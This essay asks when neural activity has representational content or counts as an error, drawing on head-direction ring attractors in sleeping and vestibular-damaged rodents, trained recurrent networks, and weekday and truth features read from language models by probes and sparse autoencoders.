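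Bassett, Wills and Cacucci (2018), in *Self-Organized Attractor Dynamics in the Developing Head Direction Circuit*, used two boxes, 20 cm and 62 cm across, to separate the cells' coordination from their stability. In pups aged 13 to 14 days, most of which would still have had their eyes closed, the thalamic cells were stable in the small box and drifted in the large one. The corners of a box seem to help steady the cells at that age, probably through touch. Bassett and colleagues fitted a decoder to recordings from the small box and applied it to recordings from the large one. The decoded heading moved smoothly but turned less than the head did, and it drifted from the true heading at about 12 or 13 degrees a second. Pairs of cells still kept the same relationships in both boxes.

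At 12 days, neither box made the cells stable, yet many of the 452 cell pairs still fired in a fixed relation. Bassett and colleagues conclude that the circuit is internally organised before it can represent heading, and that the ring does not learn this organisation from landmarks. *A self-organizing developmental framework for the head direction ring attractor*, a 2026 modelling paper, accordingly defines "attractor-like coherence" only by how the cells' activity is related.

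So the persistence of the ring's structure in sleep doesn't show that its content persists too. Nine-day-old pups are a clearer example of activity without content than older pups, provided that their rings do not yet guide any behaviour. At 13 to 14 days, the bump still follows the head's turns but with too low a gain, so it resembles the drifting compass of an adult in the dark.

On Millikan's theory, even the ring in a nine-day-old pup has a function inherited from the pup's ancestors, just as the pup's closed eyes are for seeing. If content requires learning, the ring would not yet have any. A sleeping adult has both the evolutionary history and the learning, so the evidence from pups doesn't show that the adult's activity bump lacks content.

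### Loose signals in awake animals

Damage to the inner ear can separate the cells' activity from the head's direction while the animal is awake. In *Disruption of the Head Direction Cell Signal*, Muir, Brown and colleagues (2009) blocked chinchillas' semicircular canals, the parts of the inner ear that sense turning. According to *The vestibular contribution to the head direction signal and navigation*, thalamic cells recorded afterwards had no directional tuning. Many fired in bursts, as head-direction cells do when the head sweeps through their preferred directions, but the bursts did not reliably occur in any one direction. Mice born without horizontal canals have similar cells. The researchers who studied these mice suggest, in a passage quoted by Neuroscience News, that the head-direction network's structure remains intact.

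Bursts in single cells are weak evidence for an intact bump, because uncoordinated cells could also fire in bursts. Recordings of cell pairs would be more informative. Asumbisa and colleagues found coordinated cells in mice that had lost sight and smell, but those mice still had working inner ears.

If the bump survives canal damage, the awake animal's ring could be much like a sleeping animal's, with an intact bump that moves with little or no relation to the head. But the awake animal might act on it. In the homing experiments described in the review, researchers destroyed the vestibular sense of some rats. In the light, these rats returned to their refuge as well as healthy rats did. In the dark they did much worse, and their initial directions showed no preference for the correct one. The problem lasted at least five months.

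If those rats were steering by a drifting bump, it misled them, and we would have good reason to call it wrong. If they had stopped using it, the bump may have had no more effect on their behavior than it does in sleep. The same movement of the bump could therefore be an error in an animal that steers by it and not in one that doesn't. Recording the ring during such runs would show whether the rats' directions followed the bump.

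Some organised activity has no known meaning even in healthy, awake animals. *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex* (Gonzalo Cogno et al., 2024) describes an example in mice running in place on a wheel in the dark, with no scheduled rewards. The entorhinal cells fired one after another in a repeating order, with each cycle lasting from tens of seconds to minutes. Nearly all the cells took part, and the cycles continued when the mice stopped running.

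A repeating cycle is also a loop, so a decoder could assign an angle to each stage of it. No known feature of the mouse's surroundings or behaviour corresponds to that angle. Gonzalo Cogno and colleagues suggest that the sequences might link cells over long periods or provide a template for new sequences. They could be useful in either role without representing anything. The virtual heading, unlike these sequences, has a known meaning by day, but we still need to know whether anything uses that meaning at night.

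### What a user would have to depend on

A benefit from REM activity would not by itself show that the activity has content. Suppose the wandering bump maintains the ring's connections by making neighbouring cells fire together. Any path that covered the circle would provide this benefit, whatever direction each angle represented. The bump's position would matter only if some process in the brain succeeded with the right angle and failed with the wrong one.

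The table compares this kind of upkeep with two uses that would require content: strengthening the memory of a route through a particular room, and calibrating how far the bump should move in response to a turn command. The entries are predictions of what would happen if researchers could alter the REM activity in each way while leaving the rest of the brain alone.

| Change to the ring in REM sleep | Memory of a route | Calibration of turns | Upkeep of connections |
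|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate every virtual heading by 90° | Worse | No effect | No effect |
| Halve every virtual turn | Worse | Worse | No effect, if the bump still covers the circle |
| Move the bump at random, ignoring commands | Worse | Worse | No effect, if the bump still covers the circle |
| Silence the ring | Worse | Worse | Worse |

Only the experiment in the first row tests whether the bump's absolute position has content. If the rotation impaired a route memory, the memory system would depend on which heading was active. If only halving the turns impaired it, the content would concern changes of heading, as the colliculus experiments suggest. Silencing the ring is probably the easiest of the four experiments, but it would be the least informative, because it would disrupt any use of the ring's activity.

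Memory and calibration might use the ring's activity in sleep, but neither has been shown to do so. Senzai and Scanziani mention the idea that REM sleep refines the brain's internal models, but only as a postulate. If REM sleep mutes error signals, calibration is also harder to explain, because nothing in the sleeping brain then indicates how far the head would really have turned. The brain could still train one internal estimate to agree with another, but if both were 5% too large, this training would not correct them.

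The tetrodotoxin experiment is close to a usable method because it biased the virtual turns towards one side. But the drug also biased the turns of awake mice, so any later change in their navigation could come from waking experience. Researchers would need to silence the colliculus only during REM sleep, perhaps with light. Once the colliculus had returned to normal activity, they could use a dark homing task to check whether the mice's turning gain had changed. To test the meaning of absolute headings, they would also need to rotate the virtual heading without altering the turns, which nobody has done in a sleeping mouse.

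The evidence from REM sleep currently favours a limited form of simulation, in which the bump's movements stand for turns that the muscles never made. This interpretation also requires that something use the simulated turns. The bump's position might keep the content it has in waking or might have none, but there is little reason to call it an error about the sleeping head's direction.

### Non-REM sleep

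The case for simulated turns does not apply to non-REM sleep, because the colliculus recordings linked commands to virtual turns only in REM sleep. When the population is almost silent, there is hardly a bump for the decoded angle to describe, so counting that angle as a false or simulated heading would be a mistake.

The fast sweeps across the cone are more likely to have content. If they take part in hippocampal replay, the bump's target would be the heading at some point on a remembered route. At eight times waking speed, a 90-degree turn that took one second during the day would take 125 milliseconds. The sweep's speed would then not be part of its content, because otherwise every sweep would misrepresent how fast the mouse had turned.

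Replay also provides a measured heading to compare with the bump, which the REM studies have lacked. If the mouse ran north along a corridor and then turned east, researchers know its heading at each point. When hippocampal cells replay the corridor during sleep, the bump should point north, and when they replay the next stretch, it should point east. If sweeps were unrelated to the route, the decoded heading would still fall within 30 degrees of the right one 17% of the time, so researchers would need to find clearly more matches than that.

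The comparison has to allow for replay that runs a route backwards. A mouse that ran north along a corridor faced north throughout, but in backwards replay the sequence of positions moves south. If the bump represents the remembered heading, it should still point north. If it pointed south, it would be following the direction of the replayed movement. Either result could be systematic, but each would support attributing a different content to the bump.

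Even a close match would not show whether the sweep contributed to memory. To test this, researchers could disrupt only the sweeps whose direction matched the replayed route in one group of mice, disrupt the same number of mismatched sweeps in another group, and test all the mice on the route the next day. If only the loss of matching sweeps impaired memory, a mismatched sweep could reasonably count as an error about the route, though not about the direction of the sleeping head.

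## Artificial networks that run without input

The best test of what the position of the ring's bump means during sleep would be to rotate every virtual heading by 90 degrees and leave the turns unchanged. Nobody can yet do this in a mouse, but it takes one line of code in an artificial network. Researchers who build such a network also know what they trained it to do, every input it has received and everywhere its output goes, all of which they have to infer in a mouse.

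### Training a network to follow a head

Krishna, Bredenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Conditions for Offline Reactivation in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network, whose units feed activity back to one another, to track which way a simulated head was facing. At each time step (0.02 seconds), the network received the head's turning speed but not its heading. Its 128 units drove 512 outputs, and training adjusted the connections until these outputs matched the activity of 512 simulated head-direction cells.

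Each training run lasted 100 steps, or two seconds. The head started at a random heading and made random turns, with a standard deviation of about 13 degrees per step. Krishna and colleagues added noise to every unit at every step. The training objective, the formula used to score the network's output, compared outputs with targets only during these runs, so it did not reward the network for anything it might do without input.

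### Why cancelling noise leads back to familiar states

The heading is s, the 512 target activities are f(s), the activity of the network's units is r, and the weights that turn this activity into outputs are D. Training reduces the distance between f(s) and Dr, averaged over the noise.

Krishna and colleagues show that the error at the next step can't exceed the sum of three parts. One comes from failing to update the outputs for the latest turn, another from noise left over from the previous step, and the last from new noise, which no network can cancel in advance. They then find the change in activity that makes the first two parts as small as possible, treating each step separately:

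Δr = [D† (df/ds)(ds/dt) + σ² ∇log p(r)] Δt + ση

The first term updates the network as the head turns, using D† to convert the change that the latest turn requires in the outputs into a change in the units. The second term removes noise. In it, p(r) is the probability of finding the network in state r during the task, and ∇log p(r) points towards more common states. The last term is the new noise, with strength σ.

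The second term corrects deviations away from the ring but not along it. States off the ring occur only because of noise, so they quickly become rarer with distance. If the noise in one step has variance v, the gradient at a small distance x from the ring is −x/v. Multiplying by v gives a correction of −x, which returns the activity to the ring. Along the ring, every heading is equally common, so the gradient and the correction are zero. Hand-built ring attractors also lack a correction along the ring, but here the lack follows from training.

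When the input is zero, the first term disappears. Krishna and colleagues also double the variance of the noise, which gives

Δr = σ² ∇log p(r) Δt + √2 ση

This is Langevin sampling, a statistical procedure that moves towards more probable states while adding just enough noise to visit each state, in the long run, in proportion to p(r). The network therefore returns to the states it occupied during the task, in the same proportions. Without the doubling, it would visit common states too often, and a heading twice as common as another during the task would become four times as common.

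The proof assumes that the network performs almost optimally and that p(r) stays the same throughout a run. Casco-Rodriguez, Krishna and Baraniuk (2026), in *Leakage and Second-Order Dynamics Improve Hippocampal RNN Replay*, reject the second assumption. An animal travelling to a goal is likely to be near its starting point early on and near the goal later, so the gradient changes with time and is hard to learn. This objection is serious for journeys but hardly affects the heading task, because the head starts at a random angle and all headings are equally likely at every moment.

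### What the network did without input

Krishna and colleagues ran the trained network for 200 steps with noise and no turning input. The decoded headings were distributed much as they had been during the task. The units' activity, plotted along the two directions in which it had varied most during the task, again moved along a ring.

The matching distributions are weak evidence for the theory, because the task covered all headings evenly and a bump that wandered for any other reason would eventually do the same. The ring is better evidence than the decoded headings, because the decoder averages the preferred directions of the most active outputs and so returns an angle for almost any activity, including activity off the ring. But the team shows the ring only in a plot and doesn't measure how closely the two rings match.

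In a companion task, which provides a stronger test, networks tracked position in a square arena. Krishna and colleagues trained some of them on paths that favoured a ring of locations around the centre. Without input, the positions decoded from these networks favoured the same ring, and a measure of the difference between distributions confirmed the match in five networks. The match was weaker for networks trained on paths that covered the arena evenly, because the positions decoded without input were spread less evenly.

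Networks trained and run without noise also returned to states from the task, though each run covered less of the arena. When the researchers added noise to these networks after training, the decoded positions jumped erratically. Training with noise therefore seems to matter mainly for keeping activity smooth as it moves between states. The conditions in the proof are sufficient for reactivation, as in the paper's title, but networks that don't meet them can also show it.

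The match was also partial when the head turned mostly anticlockwise during training. Without input, the decoded heading still tended to move anticlockwise, but less clearly than during the task, and it sometimes reversed. The theory predicts how often the network visits each heading. A bias in turning doesn't change that, because a head that keeps turning anticlockwise still faces every direction equally often. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why any of the bias survived. Perhaps training had built part of the average turn into the connections between units.

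### A by-product and its possible uses

Activity can therefore move along a ring without input even in a network that nobody trained to replay or simulate anything. A ring in a sleeping animal does not by itself show that the animal is simulating turns. The case for simulation in REM sleep needs other evidence, such as the link between turn commands and the bump.

Krishna and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish their explanation from one in which the brain has learned to generate realistic experience. A system trained to generate such experience should reproduce the moment-to-moment order of waking activity, whereas their theory predicts only how often each state occurs. The unbiased heading task can't distinguish the two explanations, however. If the simulated head turns independently at each step, its heading follows a random walk during the task, and noise alone would also produce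 a random walk.

Even sequences that never occurred in training are not necessarily a sign of planning. Casco-Rodriguez, Krishna and Baraniuk (2026), in *Second-Order Dynamics in Noisy RNNs Produce Exploration and Temporal Compression in Replay*, trained networks on paths through a T-shaped maze, among other tasks. Without input, activity retraced these paths and stalled at their ends. The researchers then made two changes that were not selected by optimizing any objective. First, without retraining the network, they added negative feedback that weakened persistent activity. Some paths now left one endpoint and went on to another, which no training path had done. Second, they carried forward part of each previous change in activity, which made activity reach the endpoints up to 30% sooner than in training.

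A by-product may still be useful. Doctors use the sound of a heartbeat to diagnose illness, for example, though it is a by-product of pumping blood. Krishna and colleagues likewise say that other computations could use the reactivated states, perhaps to consolidate memories. If a later stage of learning came to depend on these states, they could gain content they did not have before, according to theories that base content on use.

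This is easy to test in artificial networks. Suppose one network produces headings without input and a second network learns to steer by them. Researchers could rotate all the headings by 90 degrees and see whether the second network steers worse. The first network's activity could look exactly the same before and after the second begins to use it, so researchers could not tell from its shape whether it was being used.

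### Drift when the true heading is known

In models driven by a robot's movements, the bump has a known heading to follow. *A Spiking Neural Network Model of Rodent Head Direction* (Stentiford, Knowles and Pearson, 2022) describes a ring of simulated neurons that communicate by spikes, driven by the turns of a simulated robot. While the robot rotated on the spot with no visual correction, the typical error over the first revolution was 5.2 degrees. After three minutes, the ring's heading was off by as much as 94.5 degrees.

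Stentiford and colleagues calculated the turning signal from the robot's true heading, so the signal was almost exact. Most of the error must have arisen when the model converted turns into electric current and moved the bump. In the earlier example of the mouse in the dark, the bump was 36 degrees off from the true heading but only 9 degrees off from the sum of the turning signals. In the robot, the sum of the signals and the true turn are practically the same, so the bump is off from both, and the drift can't be redescribed as an accurate representation of the summed signals.

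However, the robot did not use the ring to steer; it rotated, circled or wandered at random regardless of how the bump moved. The drift counts as an error because the designers built the ring to follow the robot's heading, much as people gave the faulty doorbell its purpose.

The ring did have one consumer. Stentiford and colleagues trained image-recognition networks to predict the heading from the robot's camera images, and in some tests they used the ring's headings from the first revolution as labels. The best of these networks then corrected the ring, reducing its typical error on five random walks from 58–203 degrees to 3–12 degrees. This worked because the early labels were nearly right. Training on labels from the third minute would have made the network associate views with badly wrong headings.

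Stratton, Milford and colleagues (2011), in *Using Strategic Movement to Calibrate a Neural Compass*, went further and used the ring's errors to adjust its calibration. They deliberately gave the ring uneven connections, which made the bump drift, and a turning gain that did not match the head's turns. The robot first made small side-to-side movements, which helped even out the connections, and then made full turns past a single landmark. Whenever the landmark reset the bump, a learning rule also adjusted the turning gain. After calibration, the ring could follow the physical robot's heading without visual cues. When the robot skipped certain movements, calibration failed in predictable ways.

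Here the mismatch also changes how the ring responds to later turns, so it acts as an error signal. This is better evidence that the bump's function is to track heading than a simple reset would be.

### Rings that are only nearly rings

In an ideal ring attractor, every position of the bump is equally stable. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, show that almost any small change to the connections destroys this property. When they slightly altered a six-neuron model of the fly's compass, the continuous ring of stable states broke into 2 to 12 separate fixed points, where activity can stay unchanged. Nearby activity settles into some of these points and moves away from the others.

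A loop close to the original usually remains, and a theorem guarantees this if the original ring attracts nearby activity strongly enough and the change is small enough. Activity still returns to the loop quickly but now drifts slowly along it. Either stable and unstable points alternate around the loop, or the bump of activity keeps circling.

Ságodi and colleagues found such slow loops in the networks they trained to add up turns or remember an angle. Most of these loops had a few fixed points. The average error after t steps is at most t times the highest speed along the loop. If that speed is 0.05 degrees per step, the average error can't exceed 12.8 degrees after the 256 steps used in training.

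Over much longer times, the arrangement of the stable headings matters more. With eight evenly spaced stable headings and no noise, the bump settles within 22.5 degrees of where it started, but with only two it can end up 90 degrees away. Two networks that perform equally well during training can therefore differ greatly when they run for longer.

Without input, the bump will linger near the stable headings if the noise is weak, even if the head faced all directions equally often in training. An observer might mistake this pattern for memories of important directions. A bump that keeps circling could also look like a simulated turn, when the cause is only a slight imbalance in the connections.

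An approximate ring can still represent heading while the bump moves slowly, but it loses detail over longer periods. Once the bump has settled at one of eight stable points, its position shows only which eighth of the circle the original heading was in. Whether that position is an error or a coarser representation of the heading depends on how much precision the rest of the system needs.

Networks based on real wiring can come close to the ideal. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026), researchers trained 40 networks on four wiring maps of the fly's compass to hold a heading. The 36 that learned the task were off by only 0.3 to 1.6 degrees after 40 steps. Their bumps neither decayed nor grew noticeably along the ring, but the researchers call this a "knife-edge" balance. Silencing one type of neuron without retraining broke the ring,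 by the study's criteria, in 26 of 31 networks.

### What a known objective settles

Krishna and colleagues trained their network to match the simulated head's heading. If the head is at 90 degrees during training and the outputs have the pattern for 126, the objective counts that as an error. But other descriptions of the target would have produced the same scores. For example, the outputs also matched the starting heading plus the sum of the turning signals, because those signals were exact. If the researchers later made the signals 6% too strong, the heading and the sum would differ, and we could not tell from the training scores which one the network represents. Dretske's learning period faced the same difficulty.

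The objective doesn't fix the internal form of the solution either. In the fly study, networks trained with the wiring shuffled as much as possible still held a heading, but on a distorted loop that the study's test did not classify as a ring. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that penalises each new network for resembling earlier ones. The resulting networks solved standard memory tasks by keeping the information in constantly changing patterns, without fixed points or slow loops. According to *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), even networks trained with identical settings can reach different solutions, and inputs unlike those in training reveal further differences. A long run without input is one such case.

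A ring can also represent something other than heading. *Neuromorphic Spiking Ring Attractor for Proprioceptive Joint-State Estimation* (2026) describes one built on a chip to hold the angle of a neck joint. What a ring represents depends on what it is connected to and what it is for.

The objective's implications are less obvious when the input is zero. In the heading task, zero is an ordinary input that means the head has not turned, so the correct output is the previous heading. By that standard, if the network's output drifts over 200 steps of zeros, its error is the distance it has drifted, as with the ring of an animal standing still in the dark. Krishna and colleagues treat the same zeros as sleep, on the grounds that a sleeping animal is not moving, but in that case the zeros correctly indicate that the head is still.

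Networks can also be trained to treat zero differently. Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues replaced the input with zero on at least two of every three steps while the target kept moving. Their networks had to learn that a zero often means a missing reading, so a change in output after a zero is not necessarily a mistake. Wandering during the same run of zeros could therefore be an error in one network, while it remains undecided whether it is an error in theirs.

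Researchers could remove this ambiguity by adding a separate input that indicates whether a turning signal is available. They could then train the network to hold its heading when the signal is available but zero, and set no target when it is unavailable. Wandering would count as an error under this objective only in the first case. In the second, the objective would not determine whether the activity was a simulation or had no content, so researchers would have to find out whether anything used the activity.

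## Reading features of language models on unfamiliar inputs

Krishna and colleagues knew what their network was supposed to represent because they wrote the target. A language model's training objective includes no such target and scores only how well the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Researchers who want to know whether the model represents weekdays, or truth, therefore have to search the trained network and name what they find. They base those names on particular texts, so the names may no longer apply when the model receives a very different text or random characters, just as a decoder fitted to a waking mouse may not apply when the mouse is asleep.

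### How a feature gets its label

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that we can treat as a point in a space with one axis per number. A feature is a direction or shape in this space that researchers attach a meaning to.

Researchers who know which property they are looking for can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts that property of the text from the model's activations. To train a probe for truth, they record activations for many true and false statements and find the direction in activation space that best separates the two groups. The head-direction decoder works on the same principle.

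A sparse autoencoder finds features without a property chosen in advance. It rebuilds each activation x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give the quantity that its training minimises:

‖x − D·ReLU(Ex)‖² + λ‖ReLU(Ex)‖₀

The matrix E turns the activation into a long list of strengths, one for each dictionary entry, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. D combines the entries at those strengths to rebuild the activation. The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second counts the entries in use, and λ sets the penalty for each. In practice, researchers replace the count with a smoother penalty. Each entry then serves as a feature, which is active when its strength is above zero.

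These features come without names, so researchers usually collect the passages in which a feature is most active and ask another language model to describe what the passages have in common. To score the description, they can mark words in other passages, some where the feature is active and some where it isn't. A language model then uses the description to judge which marked words the feature is active on. A high score means that the description predicts where the feature is active in texts like the sample.

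A high score for a feature's description doesn't show that the network has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write and score the descriptions. In the larger models, features from trained and random networks scored about equally well. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random numbers for every token, so a repeated word got different numbers each time. Scores in the largest model fell to near chance.

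The likely reason is that even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active on "Tuesday", and a label saying so will be correct. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores didn't reflect. Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Even when a label correctly describes what activates a feature, we need other evidence that the network uses the feature.

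### A Tuesday in random text

Engels and colleagues found a feature that resembles the head-direction ring. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two language models, they grouped dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions. One group arranged the days of the week around a circle in calendar order. They also fitted a probe that turns each activation into a point (u, v), as close as possible to

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

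where d is the number of the day. If Monday is 0 and Sunday is 6, Monday lies at 0 degrees, Tuesday at 51 and Wednesday at 103. A simple decoder takes the angle of (u, v) and returns the nearest day.

Suppose, using invented coordinates, that the word "Tuesday" in an ordinary sentence gives (0.60, 0.75), which is 0.96 from the centre at an angle of 51 degrees. The model then receives random characters, and the last token gives (0.05, 0.06). That point is only 0.08 from the centre, but its angle is 50 degrees, so the decoder still returns "Tuesday". It returns an answer even when the signal is very weak, as a head-direction decoder does when given a window without spikes.

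A researcher should make three checks before deciding whether the model is in error, the label was too narrow, this reading failed or the activation has no content. The first is whether the activation lies in the usual range and has the usual shape. The second is whether the label matches the truth about the new inputs. The third is whether later layers use the activation as they did before, which the researcher can test by altering it. A researcher who started with the second check would count the random text as a mistake about the day, even though there was no day for the model to get wrong.

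### The usual range and shape

The obvious way to check a reading is to measure its distance from the circle's centre. If thousands of ordinary weekday tokens all lie at least 0.6 from the centre, a reading at 0.08 is far outside the usual range. Engels and colleagues describe the full shape as a cone because the circle's radius varies with another direction, which they call "intensity". As with the cone in non-REM sleep, someone who keeps only the angle can't tell a clear reading from one near the tip.

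An activation close to the centre can still carry information about the day, however. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The activation stayed near the direction of one of the two days, but it was 21 to 27% closer to the centre when the sentence gave both days equal weight than when the sentence was certain. A moderately short distance may therefore reflect uncertainty about the day. They read these activations at the full stop, where, for days two apart, even the activations for certain sentences lay only 0.56 of the way from the centre to the fitted ring. The usual range of distances must therefore be measured at the same position in the sentence as the new reading.

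The centre also moves. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. Readings for the same weekday were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. The team then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23, so the earlier words had mostly shifted the whole circle without turning it.

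Suppose an unfamiliar document shifts the circle by (0.40, 0.50). A Friday that would normally lie at (−0.90, −0.43) now lies at (−0.50, 0.07). Its angle from the old centre is about 172 degrees, so the decoder returns "Thursday". A token with no connection to weekdays could lie exactly at the new centre and still be read as "Tuesday", because that point is in Tuesday's direction and well away from the old centre, at a distance of 0.64. To find the new centre, the researcher can put each of the seven days in the token's place and average the resulting positions.

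Distance from the centre also doesn't show whether ordinary text would produce a reading. Once Gupta and colleagues had corrected for the shifts, the readings from web text formed seven clusters, with few readings between them. A point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday would be the right distance from the centre, but ordinary text rarely produces one. The team also measured how much a small change to the activation at each point affected later layers. The effect was smallest around the seven days and larger between them. Earlier studies had found that ordinary activations tend to lie where small changes have little effect, so a large effect may indicate an unusual activation, although Gupta and colleagues caution that it isn't known how reliable this sign is. Nobody has shown that attractor dynamics hold most language-model features in place, so we can't assume that an unusual activation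 will return to the usual states as activity on the head-direction ring does.

An activation can also look normal in the plane of the circle and be unusual in every other direction. A large error in the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction would be one warning, and the number of active features might be another. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that the number of different features active over a short story rose almost linearly as researchers added typing errors. In a separate test, typing errors lowered the model's accuracy on a standard set of exam questions. Anyone using the feature count as a warning should allow for the number of tokens, since a misspelt word usually splits into more of them. The extra features are also a reason not to treat every active feature as a sign of something in the text.

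### Testing the label on the new inputs

An activation can pass all these checks even though its label has become false. This is a known problem with truth probes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how earlier probes failed even on negated sentences, which suggested that they had learned to detect something that was only correlated with truth in their training data.

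Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a truth label survives a single conversation. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and wrote yes/no questions, balanced so that neither answer was right more often. They presented each question with both answers, recorded the activation on the word "Yes" or "No", and fitted a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers. They then summarised how well it did with a margin:

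margin = Σ_q [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, q is a question, a⁺ is its factual answer, and a⁻ is its non-factual answer. The margin is positive when factual answers score higher overall and negative when non-factual answers do, which means the label has reversed.

With no earlier conversation, the probe cleanly separated true answers from false ones. Lampinen and colleagues then added a short exchange in which a user declares it "opposite day" and the model gives two false answers. After this exchange, the probe scored false answers above true ones. It seemed to track something closer to "the answer wanted here", which in ordinary use is also the true answer. The team therefore fitted a new probe with opposite-day examples in its training data, so that an instruction to reverse the answers would no longer reverse the probe's reading.

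The team replayed two conversations, one about whether a model is conscious and one in which a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The new probe still reversed on questions about the conversation's topic, where its margin became negative, but the margin stayed roughly the same on general science questions. The model's own accuracy also fell after the chakra conversation, from 77.8% to zero on chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. The consciousness questions are a less clear test because people dispute the right answers.

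In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. They changed much less after science-fiction stories presented as fiction. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role and its underlying knowledge has not changed. They tested only a few conversations, but one that Gemma itself had taken part in gave similar results. The reversals were somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and a 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, so larger models may be more prone to them.

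If a label fails on new inputs, the information may still be there in another form. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses probes to make claims about representation testable, and the measure of information in that paper explains why a failed probe proves so little. If Z is the property and h the activation, the information that h carries about Z is

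I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activation and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains. A probe's expected loss, which measures how poorly it predicts the property, can't be smaller than H(Z | h). A low loss therefore guarantees that the activation carries information, but a high loss guarantees nothing.

If the seven weekdays are equally common, the entropy of the day, H(Z), is log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. A probe with a loss of 0.3 bits on ordinary text therefore shows that the activations carry at least 2.5 bits about the day. If the same probe has a loss of 3.1 bits on legal documents, we can't tell from that alone whether the information is gone. If a new probe fitted to legal documents has a loss of 0.4 bits, the activations there still carry at least 2.4 bits, and the old probe was decoding them incorrectly.

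*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) describes a real case of this kind. Its probes use a model's activations to predict how reliable the model's answers are. The probes could partly separate correct from incorrect answers when their training data matched the test data, but they mostly lost this ability when trained on different tasks. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset still worked well. Much the same happens when an experimenter turns a cue card and keeps using the old preferred directions.

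Some probes keep working on unfamiliar inputs, so a change of input is a reason to test a probe again rather than assume it has failed. *Legible Failures* (2026) reports on a probe for binding errors, in which a model attaches a piece of information to the wrong item in its text. The researchers fitted the probe once and left it unchanged. On six models, it detected errors better than the model's own confidence did, whether the change was new vocabulary, new distracting text or a different amount of interfering material. Its advantage averaged 0.100 (95% confidence interval 0.065 to 0.136). When two changes were combined, it kept an advantage on five of the six models.

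### Whether later layers use the feature

An accurate label for a feature does not show that the model uses the feature. Engels and colleagues tested for use with problems such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation for the named day to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this pushed the model towards the answer for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle, but it solved only 8 of the 49 problems, and random guessing would solve about 7. Finding the circle in a model therefore does not show that the model uses it for such problems.

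Interventions can also show that a plausible label is wrong. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Tuesday" lies slightly closer to Wednesday on the circle of weekdays than "very early on Tuesday", which suggested that the circle also represents the time of day. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift, but for clock times it was at most 6.3 degrees, and unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. They then had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model seems to use that other direction for the time of day, so the small shifts around the circle don't represent it.

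In the example with random characters, the researcher should remove the small deviation from the centre and see whether the model's predictions change. Inserting a full-strength "Tuesday" would be less informative. The later layers might well respond to it, but this would show only that they can use a weekday, not that they were already using one. Suppose that removing the weekday reading from an ordinary problem lowers the probability of the right answer from 60% to 15%. If removing it from the random text changes no prediction by more than a tenth of a percentage point, the model is not using "Tuesday" there in any way that affects those predictions.

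An intervention may also work differently in a new setting. Lampinen and colleagues steered a model by pushing its activations along the same direction at several points in a conversation, and at some points this had the opposite effect on the model's behaviour. A test of whether a model uses a feature on ordinary text therefore has to be repeated on unfamiliar text.

A model's output is sometimes wrong even when the feature is right. *Legible Failures* adjusted the activation only when the probe's reading disagreed with the model's output, without knowing the correct answer, and accuracy rose in all eight models. The probe had apparently found correct information that the model was failing to use, so a monitor that blamed the feature for the wrong output would have been mistaken.

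### Choosing an explanation

The table applies the checks to four invented inputs. In each case the decoder returns a day that doesn't match the text.

| Input | Decoder returns | Results of the checks | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A talk moves from Tuesday to Friday, and the model has to give the new day | Tuesday | The reading is in the usual range. The model answers "Tuesday", and moving the activation to Friday corrects the answer. | The model is in error |
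| The second item in a numbered list | Tuesday | The reading is in the usual range, but the text names no day. Removing it makes the model worse at predicting the word "third". | The label was too narrow |
| A Friday in a legal document | Thursday | The circle has shifted. A new decoder returns "Friday", and the model uses the day correctly. | The reading failed |
| Random characters | Tuesday | The reading is close to the centre. Removing it changes nothing. | The activation has no weekday content |

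In the second case, the feature might represent a place in a sequence, and weekdays were the only sequences in the texts used to label it. But a researcher could make any label fit by widening it, which is the disjunction problem again. A wider label is worth accepting only if it predicts new cases and matches how later layers use the feature.

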